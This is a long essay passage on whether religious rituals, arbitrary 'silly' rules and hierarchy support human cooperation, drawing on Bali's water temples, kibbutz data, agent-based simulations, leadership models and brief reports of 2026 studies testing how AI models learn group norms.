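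### Do costly rituals reveal who will cooperate?

People tend to trust those who make sacrifices for a religion. In *Costly Signaling Increases Trust, Even Across Religious Affiliations*, Christians put more trust in people who gave to religious charities or kept religious food rules, whether those people were Christians or Muslims. LEVYNA's *Costly signals induce more trustworthiness when used in religious settings like pilgrimages* (2023) describes five studies of the pilgrimage to Santiago de Compostela, which found that religious signals earn more trust than secular ones.

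It is less clear whether such people deserve the trust. Kundtová Klocová and colleagues cite an earlier field study in Mauritius, in which people who took part in an extreme ritual gave more to the temple than those who took part in a prayer. But nobody assigned them to one or the other, and the temple had organized the ritual, so the study provides little evidence of how they would treat a stranger.

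Laboratory experiments published in 2026, which LEVYNA reports involved more than 2,200 people, had mixed results. When participants had to decide quickly, expensive signals separated cooperative people from selfish ones fairly well, but sending one did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. When participants had time to think, cooperative people tended to choose cheap signals, which better predicted who later gave to a common pot. Modest, regular commitments may therefore identify reliable group members as well as painful initiations do.

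### Keeping the gatherings and dropping the doctrine

Someone curating a society's values might want to keep the weekly meeting, the songs and the shared meal but drop the god. Little is lost if these practices keep the group together without the doctrine. If they don't, the curator faces the problem in the coin example. Members who no longer think that fasting pleases God may feel it as a loss of 12 coins instead of 4, and leave. If the group stops asking them to fast, free riders can join without giving anything up.

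According to LEVYNA's *New paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences* (2026), Martin Lang and others propose that people learn to value rituals in two ways. They may repeat a ritual because it has felt good or won approval before, without thinking about what it achieves. Or they may reason from what their culture has taught them about its effects, for instance that it heals the sick. Only the second way requires doctrine. On this theory, a pleasant weekly meal could outlive the belief behind it, but few people would continue a painful ritual such as putting hooks through their skin. The theory is new, and Cigán, Krátký and colleagues, including Lang, noted in their commentary *Ritual Explained?* (2024) that researchers had yet to model properly what belief adds to ritual.

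Some groups have tried to build congregations without a god. Felix Adler founded the Ethical Culture movement in New York in the 1870s, and it still holds Sunday meetings but has remained small. Two comedians started the Sunday Assembly in London in 2013, with songs and talks. It spread to dozens of cities within a few years, but many of its branches then closed. These cases show that people will gather without a doctrine, but that these gatherings can struggle to grow or last. However, many new churches close too, and attendance figures don't measure how members treat each other or anyone else.

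A better measurement comes from secular kibbutzim, where each additional weekly meal in the communal dining hall was associated with members taking about 0.28 shekels less from the envelope. Someone who ate all 21 meals there would take about 6 shekels less than someone who ate none, which is about the same as the gap between religious men who prayed daily and those who didn't. But the statistical evidence for the link with meals was weak, and members who already felt close to their neighbours may have eaten with them more often. Communal events such as concerts and lectures, which members attended about twice a month, had no detectable link with cooperation.

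Communal dinners also proved easy to give up. After an economic crisis in the mid-1980s, some kibbutzim cancelled them as part of a move towards private households. The religious kibbutzim were in better financial shape and faced less pressure to change, so the crisis did not test both groups equally. Still, members can vote to cancel a dinner that has become too expensive, whereas Orthodox men believe they must pray together whatever the expense.

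## Can a practice be useful when nobody can say why?

Kibbutz members who voted to cancel their communal dinners could see what they were losing, but reformers sometimes can't. In the 1970s, planners pressed rice farmers in Bali, Indonesia, to abandon planting dates set through temple rites. The planners did not know that these dates protected the harvest from pests, which then destroyed much of the crop. Lansing and Puranam (2021), in *Blind Beliefs in Bali*, tell this story to business students as a warning to reformers. It is one of the few cases in which people gave up a religious practice, saw the damage within a few years and resumed the practice.

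### Bali's water temples

Balinese rice farmers flood their terraces from rivers and springs. Those who share a flow of water belong to a *subak*, an association that elects its leaders, makes its own rules and fines members who steal water. Subaks have existed since at least the eleventh century. Each one makes offerings at the temple where its water rises, and sends pilgrims with part of the harvest to the Goddess of the Crater Lake. Members meet in the temple forecourt every month to share information about pests and agree on when to plant. Larger temples link several subaks. At one weir, which waters 350 hectares, representatives of ten subaks meet once a year to choose a planting pattern for all of them.

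Planting dates matter because rice pests starve when every field in a wide area lies fallow at once. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) reports pest losses of around 1% where farmers harvest together and more than 50% where they crop continuously. But dry fields need the most water at the start of a planting, so there may not be enough if everyone plants together.

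In the 1970s the Asian Development Bank was trying to raise Indonesia's rice production. Its consultants recommended planting new high-yielding varieties, and planting more often because these grew faster than Balinese rice. The government adopted both ideas, held competitions for the best harvests and discouraged the temple schedules. According to the US National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*, the scheme cost $54 million. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali.

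Harvests rose at first. Within a year or two, local officials reported "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". Planners dismissed this as coincidence and urged farmers to use more pesticide, which made the pests worse. Breeders then supplied a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but it succumbed to a virus. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. In some areas farmers lost nearly the whole crop. When they asked for the temple schedules back, officials scolded them for religious conservatism.

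Harvests began to recover only after farmers, without waiting for instructions, went back to planting together. Lansing and Puranam quote the bank's final evaluation, in which the evaluators called the "high technology and bureaucratic solution" counterproductive and the main cause of the declines between 1982 and 1985. The evaluators admitted that failing to appreciate the traditional system had led to heavy losses.

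Some people understood the system better than others. Stephen Lansing, the anthropologist who began studying the temples' role in 1983, doubts that any single farmer or priest could have explained all of it. But *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 newspaper article, says that the farmers had known for centuries how it worked. Lansing and Miller also surveyed farmers and found that those upstream and downstream had different worries, in line with their positions. So farmers probably understood their own part. It was much harder to know how many subaks should plant together. Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of 172 subaks along two rivers and tried seven arrangements, from one schedule for everybody to a separate one for each subak. The temples' arrangement gave the best harvests. Nobody in Bali had made that calculation, and the consultants had no reason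 to think there was anything to calculate, because they knew the temples only as a "rice cult".

### Two farmers and one stream

Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other, who each choose one of two planting dates. A perfect harvest counts as 1. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer takes all the water needed and the downstream farmer loses a share δ of the crop. If they plant on different dates, both have enough water, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ.

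| | Downstream plants on date A | Downstream plants on date B |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream plants on date A** | 1 and 1 − δ | 1 − ρ and 1 − ρ |
| **Upstream plants on date B** | 1 − ρ and 1 − ρ | 1 and 1 − δ |

(The upstream farmer's harvest comes first in each cell.)

Suppose the water shortage destroys half a crop (δ = 0.5) and pests destroy 60% (ρ = 0.6). The downstream farmer gets 0.5 of a full crop by planting on the same date as the upstream farmer, and 0.4 otherwise. Both farmers then want to plant on the same date and only have to agree on which one. A temple can announce a date, and neither farmer has any reason to disobey, so the temple doesn't need the power to punish, as Lansing and Miller point out.

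With milder pests (ρ = 0.3), planting together yields 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 in total, and planting apart yields 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Joint planting is still better for the two farmers combined, but the downstream farmer gets only 0.5 from it and would get 0.7 by planting apart. The upstream farmer wants to match dates and the downstream farmer wants to avoid a match, so no pair of dates satisfies both. If each picks a date at random, they match half the time and their combined harvest averages 1.45. Worse pests could raise that harvest, because at ρ = 0.6 the downstream farmer would also do better by matching, and the two could settle on a shared date and harvest 1.5.

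More generally, joint planting gives the larger total harvest whenever ρ is more than half of δ, but the downstream farmer accepts it without extra water only when ρ is at least δ. Between those limits, the upstream farmer can make joint planting acceptable by giving up some water. If the two split the loss of 0.5 equally, each harvests 0.75, compared with 0.7 if they plant apart. Neither gains by switching dates as long as the upstream farmer bears between 40% and 60% of the loss.

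But a promise of water is easier to break than an agreed date. Once the downstream farmer has planted, the upstream farmer could keep all the water and harvest 1 instead of 0.75. The two-farmer game leaves out whatever prevents this. Within a subak, fines help, and it also helps that members can see each other's fields, intermarry and expect to deal with each other for decades. It is less clear why one subak would keep its promises to another.

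### What the critics dispute

Other scholars of Bali have attacked this account for years. Hauser-Schäublin (2012), in *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, groups the objections into three kinds. First, she and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt argue that local lords helped run irrigation, so the temples were never simply democratic gatherings of farmers. Second, Andrew Vayda and Daniel Falvo question whether the temples controlled pests. Vayda noted that the two insects that did the most damage after the Green Revolution had been much less of a threat before it, and suggested other causes for the outbreaks. The third objection is that Lansing selected evidence to fit a theory.

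Lansing and Thérèse de Vet replied in 2012. They agreed that the pesticides had also killed insects that eat the pests. But their own surveys of Balinese fields in the 1990s had found significantly fewer pests of every kind where subaks left their land fallow together. An experiment that seemed to show the opposite had used plots ten metres square, far too small to starve an insect that can fly to the next field. They also cited work in Java suggesting that joint planting controls pests over areas of 10 to 100 hectares but works poorly over thousands, because the pests' natural enemies then recover too slowly. The lords had taxed the rice without managing the water, and the priests didn't manage it either, but the temples gave farmers a place to make decisions about it.

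Hauser-Schäublin wrote that the reply ignored the charge of selective evidence and instead addressed whether Bali had any pests before the 1970s, which Vayda had never asked.

The dispute over lords matters for the history of hierarchy, but the abandoned schedules could have protected the rice even if Lansing is wrong about it. Vayda's objection is more serious. The planners changed the rice, the pesticides, the frequency of planting and the dates all at once, and Lansing and Miller acknowledge that the new varieties were more vulnerable to pests. The best answer to Vayda is that harvests seem to have recovered without farmers giving up the new rice. According to the 1994 article, they were still growing the new hybrids and applying fertilizer after the joint schedules had returned. Still, most of this evidence comes from one research programme. MacRae (2012) remarks in *Lansing—Response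 to Critics* that the argument has always been mainly Lansing's own, despite his many collaborators.

### The goddess, the meetings and the calendar

The Balinese system contained a belief (the goddess gives the water), some practices (offerings, a ritual calendar, joint planting) and an institution (the subaks and their meetings). The planners removed only some of these. The 1994 article mentions in passing that farmers gave up the planting cycles but never the temple ceremonies. People went on worshipping the goddess throughout the years of failed harvests, so belief and ceremony were not enough to save the rice without the planting schedule.

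The schedule may still have needed the goddess. Hinduism Today's *Bali's Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989) quotes someone who had to settle a quarrel over a new canal that would draw water from below a spring. The speaker asked the farmers whether the goddess might let the spring dry up if they fought over her gift, then brought them to the temple, where they reached an agreement. The canal went ahead, and the farmers still worry about the spring. In this account, fear of supernatural punishment helped people share water, which the two-farmer game doesn't fully explain. But this is a single anecdote, and the meeting at the temple may have mattered more than the threat.

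The calendar seems the easiest part to replace. Hinduism Today reports that Lansing found it accurate in setting the best planting times, but by the early 1990s he was working with programmers on software to help farmers and officials fit new rice varieties into joint schedules. In principle, a government office could even have chosen the dates in the 1970s, if it had known that someone needed to choose them. Instead, the planners replaced the coordination with a competition.

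Bali is therefore good evidence that a religious institution can do practical work that outsiders fail to see, but weaker evidence that cooperation needs fear of a god. When pests are bad, each farmer gains by following the common schedule, whereas in the ten-person coin game each player gains by cheating. People also remember Bali because abandoning the custom went wrong. The Green Revolution ended farming customs in many countries, and people rarely write about the ones whose loss made no difference.

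### Can a pointless rule be useful?

Joint planting turned out to have a function of its own, but some researchers argue that a rule can help a group even without one. They call an enforced rule "silly" if the conduct it governs has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, as with a dress code. People who live by such rules do not find them silly, and religions contain many of them.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) describes arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows, keep them warm in smoke and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers followed, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a gun. One man makes much longer arrows and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not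 socialize with the village.

A newcomer who sees someone mocked over feathers learns that people here punish those who break rules, and may reasonably guess, before anything is stolen, that they would punish a thief too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this idea with groups of 100 members. In each round, members meet in pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander, while an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders and others never do, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. A silly rule doesn't affect the victim's payoff. Members don't know how many of the others are punishers, but they learn a little from every encounter, and they can leave the group for a guaranteed payoff of 0. Ignoring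 the payoff lost by punishing, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the group are punishers.

Suppose that 60% of a group's members punish rule violations, but something has shaken the members' confidence in this. In the simulation, shaken members still guess 60%, but they are so unsure that seeing a single bystander fail to punish lowers their guess to 40%. A confident member's guess would fall only to about 59%. At 40%, being the victim under an important rule means an expected loss of 0.2, so a shaken member may leave a group that was worth staying in. Now add nine encounters involving silly rules for every one involving an important rule, without reducing the number of important ones. Nine times out of ten, the member can observe the next bystander at no risk. The shaken member can therefore stay, see enough punishers to recover confidence, and keep contributing to a sound group.

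When punishers gave up little to punish, about 75% of the groups with this many silly rules still existed after 250 periods, with 50 members on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. The researchers also tried groups in which only 40% were punishers, where members would do better to leave. Of these, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, so the rules helped members recognize both failing and healthy groups.

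The benefit depends on a small signaling loss, which is the payoff that punishers in the model give up in every encounter to show that they are willing to punish. When members already knew how many punishers there were, they learned nothing from silly rules and only lost payoff. At a signaling loss of 0.02 per encounter, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly and those with the fewest kept their size. The researchers do not give an exact break-even point, but the payoffs allow a rough estimate. If 60% of the group are punishers, a member gains 0.2 on average when in the victim's position, which is half the time, so each important encounter is worth 0.1. A punisher who also has nine silly encounters takes the signaling loss ten times for that 0.1, and so does worse by staying once the loss exceeds 0.01 per encounter. Without silly rules, the break-even point would be 0.1.

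An afternoon's fast might meet that standard, but four hours a day of arrow-making seems too demanding. The model also assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If the neighbours who complain about uncovered hair don't care about fraud, a strictly enforced dress code is weak evidence that a contract is safe.

### Learning to punish with harmless berries

A second model concerns skill. In the 2022 paper *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put software agents in a small two-dimensional world full of berries. The agents were neural networks that started out acting at random and learned by trial and error. Each berry gave 4 points, but one of the 24 colours was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every later berry gave it only 1 point. By then it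 had eaten so many others that it could hardly discover which one had poisoned it. The maize cooks who add ash to the pot without knowing that it prevents pellagra face a similar difficulty.

Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared in a different colour to the other agents, and anyone who then hit it gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20. Other groups had a second taboo, enforced in the same way, on a harmless berry.

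Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. Agents with a taboo on that berry learned to avoid it, because punishment came much sooner after eating it than the effects of the poison did. Agents with both taboos learned faster and spent less time poisoned. They eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the groups with one taboo, although twice as many of their berries were forbidden.

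Köster and colleagues explain that agents must learn to recognize each forbidden berry separately to obey the rules, but enforcing any rule takes the same skills of spotting an offender, chasing it and aiming. Banning the harmless berry gave the agents more offenders to practise on, so they became competent enforcers earlier, and their enforcement taught everyone to avoid the poisonous berry.

Each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, while a poisoned agent lost 3 points on each berry it ate. One punishment over a harmless berry therefore lost the group about as many points as seven berries eaten while poisoned. The second taboo brought a net benefit only in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and found significantly higher total scores in three of them, two of which remained significant after correcting for making ten comparisons.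 Once the agents knew both rules, the advantage in total score disappeared.

In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the number of agents, the number of colours and the delay before the poison acted. The pointless taboo tended to help more in crowded worlds and where the poison was harder to identify, though the pattern was uneven. Some groups with only the useful taboo learned not to shoot at innocent agents but later started again, which did not happen in groups with both taboos.

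If people learn in a similar way, small religious rules could matter for cooperation even when the god concerned has no interest in honesty. Belief in a god who cares only about diet does not change the penalty people expect for cheating in the coin game, but neighbours who have practised enforcing dietary rules might be quicker to punish a cheat. However, a simulation of agents eating berries is limited evidence about people. The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for punishing, so they did not show that either would arise naturally. They also say that higher scores in a simulation do not establish why human societies came to have such rules. And a society that already has trained police and judges may resemble the agents late in training, when the extra taboo no longer helped.

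### Newcomers who miss the point

Both models depend on members who enforce the silly rules along with the important ones. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules. People in the group might find it harder to tell whether anyone was enforcing the rules. Two related studies from 2026 test how well AI systems learn silly rules, but not whether the rules do any good.

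*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting where everyone else followed an arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. A red cross appeared over anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the newcomer had to complete errands without breaking it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44%, but reached 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. The best human performances averaged 88%.

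The models learned mainly from their own punishments. GPT-5.6 Sol once inferred that it must keep its distance from members of other groups, and kept this conclusion while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without a penalty. It revised the conclusion only when its own move drew a red cross. People reported relying much more on watching others.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness when a newcomer joined a group of AI agents and copied individual members' habits along with the group's hidden rule. The agents shared their reasoning only with those who followed the rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message, but nobody enforced the habits. The newcomer kept copying the habits even when they included writing a sonnet first and its messages were limited to 200 words, so it often ran out of room for the answer. Children copy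 pointless actions too, as the puzzle-box experiments showed, but the paper cites evidence that they copy less when copying has greater drawbacks.

Later models may do better at both tasks. For now, an AI agent in an unfamiliar community could overlook a rule that people care about or treat one member's quirk as a rule. Either mistake would obscure the information silly rules are supposed to provide.

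### Magic against bullets

Some useful practices, unlike silly rules, may require a false belief about the world. For example, armed raiders might repeatedly attack a village whose young men run away each time. If an elder offers the young men magic that is supposed to make people bulletproof, and they believe in it, they may stand and fight and drive the raiders away.

The magic does not stop bullets, so a man who trusts it takes more risks, and for him the belief is a mistake. But defending a village resembles contributing to a common pot. Suppose each of ten men who fights faces danger as bad for him as losing 10 coins, and gives all ten men 2 coins' worth of safety each. If the men judge the danger correctly, each expects to lose 8 coins by fighting, so they all run and gain nothing. If they believe the magic reduces the danger to 1 coin, each expects to gain 1 by fighting, so they all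 fight. Each then gets 20 coins' worth of safety in exchange for 10 of danger, so the false belief leaves each man 10 coins better off on average.

The average does not show that some men die because of the belief. Cultural group selection can still favour a belief like this, however many believers it kills, because villages that hold it survive raids. The gain is also limited to the group. If the raiders acquire the same magic, they will attack more bravely, and both sides may end up with more deaths and no more safety.

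The belief could survive casualties if the magic came with conditions, such as a ban on stealing and on certain foods. When someone was shot, the others could conclude that he had broken a condition, and they would take every survivor as evidence that the magic worked. This would make the belief almost impossible to disprove from inside the village. Some conditions might also do good by restraining armed young men.

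### When a belief could erode trust

Beliefs that help nobody can have the same protection. Belief in witchcraft, the supposed power to harm others by supernatural means, may be an example.

Fear of witches gives people reason to distrust even generous neighbours, because a witch may strike anyone and is usually someone the victim knows. The same fear may also encourage some cooperation. A rich farmer who fears a witch's envy may share more, and a bad-tempered one may behave better to avoid being accused. The Ik's Earth spirits encourage sharing in a similar way, but they trouble only people who don't share.

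A survey could show whether believers in witchcraft trust others less than nonbelievers do, but it could not easily show why. The belief might make people distrustful, or distrustful people might be more likely to suspect witchcraft, and poverty and disease might encourage both. Researchers could control for local conditions by studying the children of emigrants, who grow up with different courts and hospitals. But parents pass on many things besides beliefs about witches, so that comparison would not establish the cause either.

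A believer can defend witchcraft with the same argument a Balinese farmer could have used for the temples: the custom is old, the ancestors knew more than we do, and outsiders who laugh at it don't understand what it prevents. But a custom's age shows little more than that it has not yet destroyed the group that keeps it, because, as Wynn and colleagues point out, a group that punishes deviation can keep almost any arbitrary rule in place. If a village punishes people who refuse to join in accusing a witch, the accusations can continue long after most villagers have come to doubt them privately.

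The Balinese farmer could point to harvests as evidence in that argument. Yields fell within a few years of the change and recovered after the farmers reversed it, and officials who didn't believe in the goddess could check both. Trust has no similar measure, and a village that gave up its fear of witches might wait a generation to learn whether its people were cooperating more.

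## What did hierarchy do for cooperation?

A Balinese subak, or farmers' irrigation association, elects its leaders and fines members who steal water, so its farmers accept some hierarchy. We can't infer from this whether they think anyone deserves obedience by birth, or whether the irrigation would suffer without that belief. People use "hierarchy" to mean at least three things, and each can exist without the others.

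A *chain of command* settles who decides, so people don't all have to agree with one another. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, but if each officer directs ten people, 111 officers can pass an instruction to all thousand in three steps. *Unequal power* means that some people can punish others, or take from them, without risking the same in return. *Respect for rank* is the belief that certain people deserve obedience, perhaps because of their parents or their closeness to a god. These can exist separately. For example, a crew can obey a captain whom it may vote out next season, and a conquered village can pay tribute to a lord it despises.

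Chatbots that give advice as though only the user's wishes mattered would mainly weaken people's respect for rank, leaving formal authorities such as police and managers in place. The harm to cooperation would therefore depend on how much of hierarchy's usefulness came from that respect.

### When a paid enforcer is worth having

Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, asked when self-interested people would agree that they benefit from being ruled. Their model resembles the coin game played over many rounds. Some players give, watch everyone else and punish cheats. Others give but don't watch, and a third group keep their coins until someone punishes them.

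Multiplying the model's standard values by ten makes them match the coin game, so that each giver puts in 10 coins and the pot doubles. Watching one person for one round costs half a coin. Suppose that *n* players all give and all watch each other. Each gains 10 coins from cooperation but pays to watch *n* − 1 others, which leaves

10 − 0.5 × (*n* − 1).

Now suppose they hire one more person, who gives nothing but watches all *n* of them in return for a share of the pot. Cooperation produces a gain of 10*n* coins, and the watching uses up 0.5*n*. If several candidates compete for the job, the leader's share falls until leading pays no better than following. The remaining 9.5*n* coins are then split equally among *n* + 1 people, and each gains

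9.5 × *n* / (*n* + 1).

| Number of givers | Each person's gain if everyone watches everyone | Each person's gain with a paid leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 21 | 0 | 9.1 |

With these numbers, the paid leader becomes the better arrangement once there are six givers. In a group of ten, the leader takes about 14 of the 200 coins in the pot, spends 5 on watching and keeps about 9.

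Some of this advantage comes from avoiding duplicate work, since ten people who all watch each other make 90 checks a round and a leader makes ten. But Hooper and colleagues got similar results when they removed that saving. The bigger problem for the leaderless group is motivation. A member of the group of ten who gives but stops watching saves 4.5 coins and still benefits from the others' watching. As more members stop, cheating becomes safe again. A leader paid a share of the pot has a reason to keep watching, because cheating reduces the leader's income. Because only some members watch in the full model, the point at which a leader becomes worthwhile may not be exactly six.

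Whaling fits the model fairly well. In northern Alaska in the nineteenth century, Inuit hunted bowhead whales in crews of seven to ten under a formal chief, who also managed the sharing of the meat. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit used one-man kayaks to drive much smaller beluga whales into shallow water, and each hunter kept what he speared. They had less to coordinate and little opportunity to free ride, and their leaders had much less authority.

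War is another task that needs many people and tempts each to hang back. In a standard sample of the world's traditional societies, 81% of foraging peoples had some kind of leader in battle, although only 7% had a formal one. Among peoples who grew crops in gardens or shifting fields, 55% had formal war leaders. Hooper and colleagues point out that such correlations can't show that followers benefited, because strong men may assert themselves more when conflict gets worse.

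Players in this model accept a leader because they earn more that way, so they need no respect for rank. They choose the candidate who charges least. A leader they can't replace could take up to half the pot, which is 100 coins instead of 14, before the ten givers would do as well by disbanding. A leader can also charge more if followers would lose a lot by revolting, or if they have learned skills that are useful only under that leader.

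### How followers get stuck with a despot

Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, tried to explain why people who had lived as equals would accept a despot. A would-be despot in a band of equals has no soldiers, and would need soldiers to seize the food to pay them with.

In their simulation, people live in groups on 50 patches of land and inherit from their parents a preference for having a leader or for having none. Each generation, a group may produce a surplus, for instance by building an irrigation system, but larger groups find this harder to organize. The chance of success is e^(−*gn*), where *n* is the number of people and *g* sets how quickly the chance falls as the group grows. In one set of runs, *g* was 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one, so 20 people succeed 14% of the time without a leader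 and 82% of the time with one. Even if the leader keeps half the surplus, the followers get about three times as much, on average, as they would without a leader. When the researchers lowered the leaderless *g* to 0.02, which raises the success rate of 20 people to 67%, the preference for leaders did not spread.

Where hierarchy spread, the extra food supported more children, and in one simulation run groups grew from about 40 people to about 80. People who still wanted no leader had to compete for land with a much larger neighbouring group and died out. Nobody had forced followers to give up living without a leader, but they could no longer return to it on the same land.

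Followers could still move to another leader. When moving was safe, leaders had to share most of the surplus or lose their followers. When one in five people died while moving, those who put up with a greedy leader left more descendants than those who fled, and leaders took more over the generations. Powers and Lehmann compare this with Peru, where early states arose in narrow farming valleys that were hard to leave, and with the Amazon basin, where farmers had plenty of other land and states formed less readily.

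The simulation also produces something like a ruling family, even though nobody in the model believes that leadership should be hereditary. A leader who keeps more of the surplus has more children, and the next leader is drawn at random from the local people who favour having a leader. The next leader is therefore more likely to be one of the current leader's children.

Both models assume that leaders are useful. Powers and Lehmann set *g* lower for groups that have a leader, so their simulation shows what follows if leaders help, but other evidence is needed to show that they do. That evidence is thinnest for the transition to hierarchy. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm remarked that researchers have good descriptions of societies before and after the transition, but none from during it (Archaeology, *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures*, 2014). The transition may also have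 happened in more than one step. In *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures*, Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022) found an intermediate phase in which leaders rise and are then replaced by newcomers.

### How foragers hold leaders down

Boehm spent years searching descriptions of foragers and small tribes for cases in which ordinary people restrained their leaders. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that humans are as inclined to dominate each other as other apes are, and that nomadic foragers stay equal only because the weak unite against the strong. These foragers firmly expect a leader to be generous, even-tempered and modest, and never to give orders.

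Foragers first use gossip and ridicule against people who try to dominate others. The !Kung of the Kalahari may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief", and when a Hadza man tried to persuade others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny. If mockery fails, people ignore the leader's instructions, choose another leader or move away. Geronimo's Apache followers left when his raids became close to suicidal. As a last resort, foragers kill, as Inuit bands did when they executed men who murdered repeatedly. They often chose one of the man's relatives to do it so that nobody would seek revenge.

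These bands cooperate a great deal. They share the meat of large animals across the whole group and decide where to move by talking until they agree, because a band that splits loses the benefits of sharing. Their leaders advise, and people respect them for being wise or skilled. So respect for inherited or sacred rank can't be necessary for cooperation at this scale.

Foragers are good at settling quarrels before they turn violent but bad at stopping them once they do, because nobody has the recognized authority to step in. Some people who tried to make peace were killed. Boehm describes homicide as quite frequent even among the simpler foraging peoples, and a killer usually just moves to another band.

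Boehm used whatever sources had something useful to report, and he admits that this was not a careful sample. His survey therefore shows that followers on several continents restrain their leaders, but not how often they succeed. The equality he describes is mainly among men, and it is found in small groups. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) puts a typical band at 20 to 30 people, and notes that group decisions become unwieldy and chiefs commonly reappear once people live in groups of hundreds or thousands.

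### Sacrifice, cavalry and the growth of states

Religion may have helped chiefs keep their position. Joseph Watts and colleagues tested this idea in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), applying the family-tree method from their earlier study of punishing spirits in the Pacific to 93 Austronesian societies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did human sacrifice create social stratification?* reports evidence of human sacrifice in 67% of the highly stratified societies, where a family's position was unlikely to change within a generation, compared with 37% of moderately stratified societies and 25% of egalitarian ones. On the reconstructed tree, societies with human sacrifice were more likely to become highly stratified and less likely to return to equality. People of high rank usually ordered the killing, and the victims usually ranked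 below them.

This is evidence that a sacred practice can protect rank, but a stable class system is not necessarily a cooperative society. Commoners who saw a priest strangle one of their neighbours may have concluded that the chief was holy, which would strengthen respect for rank, or only that the chief was dangerous, which would strengthen unequal power. The study can't show which happened. If the practice worked mainly through fear, it supports the view that such beliefs were tools of exploitation.

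The Seshat databank has some evidence on a separate question, whether rank helped societies grow. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used data on 373 societies from 35 regions to compare 17 possible causes of growth in a society's size, in the number of levels in its administration, army and settlements, and in the specialization of its government. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of causes, using much the same kind of regression as in their disputed work on moralizing gods. War and farming again predicted growth best. The joint spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect, followed by other military technology, productive farming and the time since farming began.

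Hardly anything else predicted growth. Irrigation, markets and public works did not, and human sacrifice and class divisions had no statistically significant effect. The number of levels of command did not predict later growth in size or in specialized government either. So in these data, steep hierarchy looks more like a result of whatever made states grow than a cause of it.

That need not contradict Watts, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Human sacrifice could make it harder for Pacific commoners to gain status and still not make any society larger. The finding is also consistent with the paid-leader model. Turchin and colleagues treat theories about war as rivals to theories about the useful services that states provide, but defence is one of those services. A society threatened by horsemen benefits greatly from a large army, but each member is better off letting others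 fight. Hooper and colleagues would expect people to accept a leader under those conditions, though a conqueror could also impose one.

The null results call for caution because cavalry may again partly stand for being in Eurasia, and because there is little independent work to compare the results with. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical work on history, found eight quantitative studies of how complex societies evolved, six of which draw on Seshat. Turchin and colleagues also think factors that did not drive growth probably help to maintain it, as moralizing gods may do.

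### Leaders in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the power to punish. In a 2009 study that Powers and Lehmann cite, Rick O'Gorman, Joseph Henrich and Mark van Vugt had small groups play a game much like the one with the common pot. In some groups every player could pay to punish others, and in others only one designated player could. Cooperation rose to the same level in both, but the groups with a single punisher ended up with more money. The punisher was an ordinary participant whose only authority came from the rules of the game.

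A good leader's influence may last after the threat of punishment is gone. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* (2019), people whose leaders had contributed generously to the pot gave more themselves, even in a final decision that they made once, in secret and with no risk of a penalty. Generous fellow players had less influence than generous leaders. The researchers concede that people may have been repeating what they had done for several rounds.

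Leaders can also weaken cooperation. *The Integrative Effects of Leading by Example and Follower Traits* (2018) varied how good an example the leader set, and groups whose leader set a bad example cooperated less than groups with no leader. This is a problem for anyone who values rank for its own sake, since people who defer to whoever holds the position will follow bad leaders too. But laboratory groups are small and last only an hour or two, so they are limited evidence about loyalty to a royal house.

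### Commons and cities without visible rulers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 largely for showing that people can manage shared pastures, forests and water without a state or private owners. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. The villagers voted on the rules, and a local official fined people who broke them and kept half of each fine.

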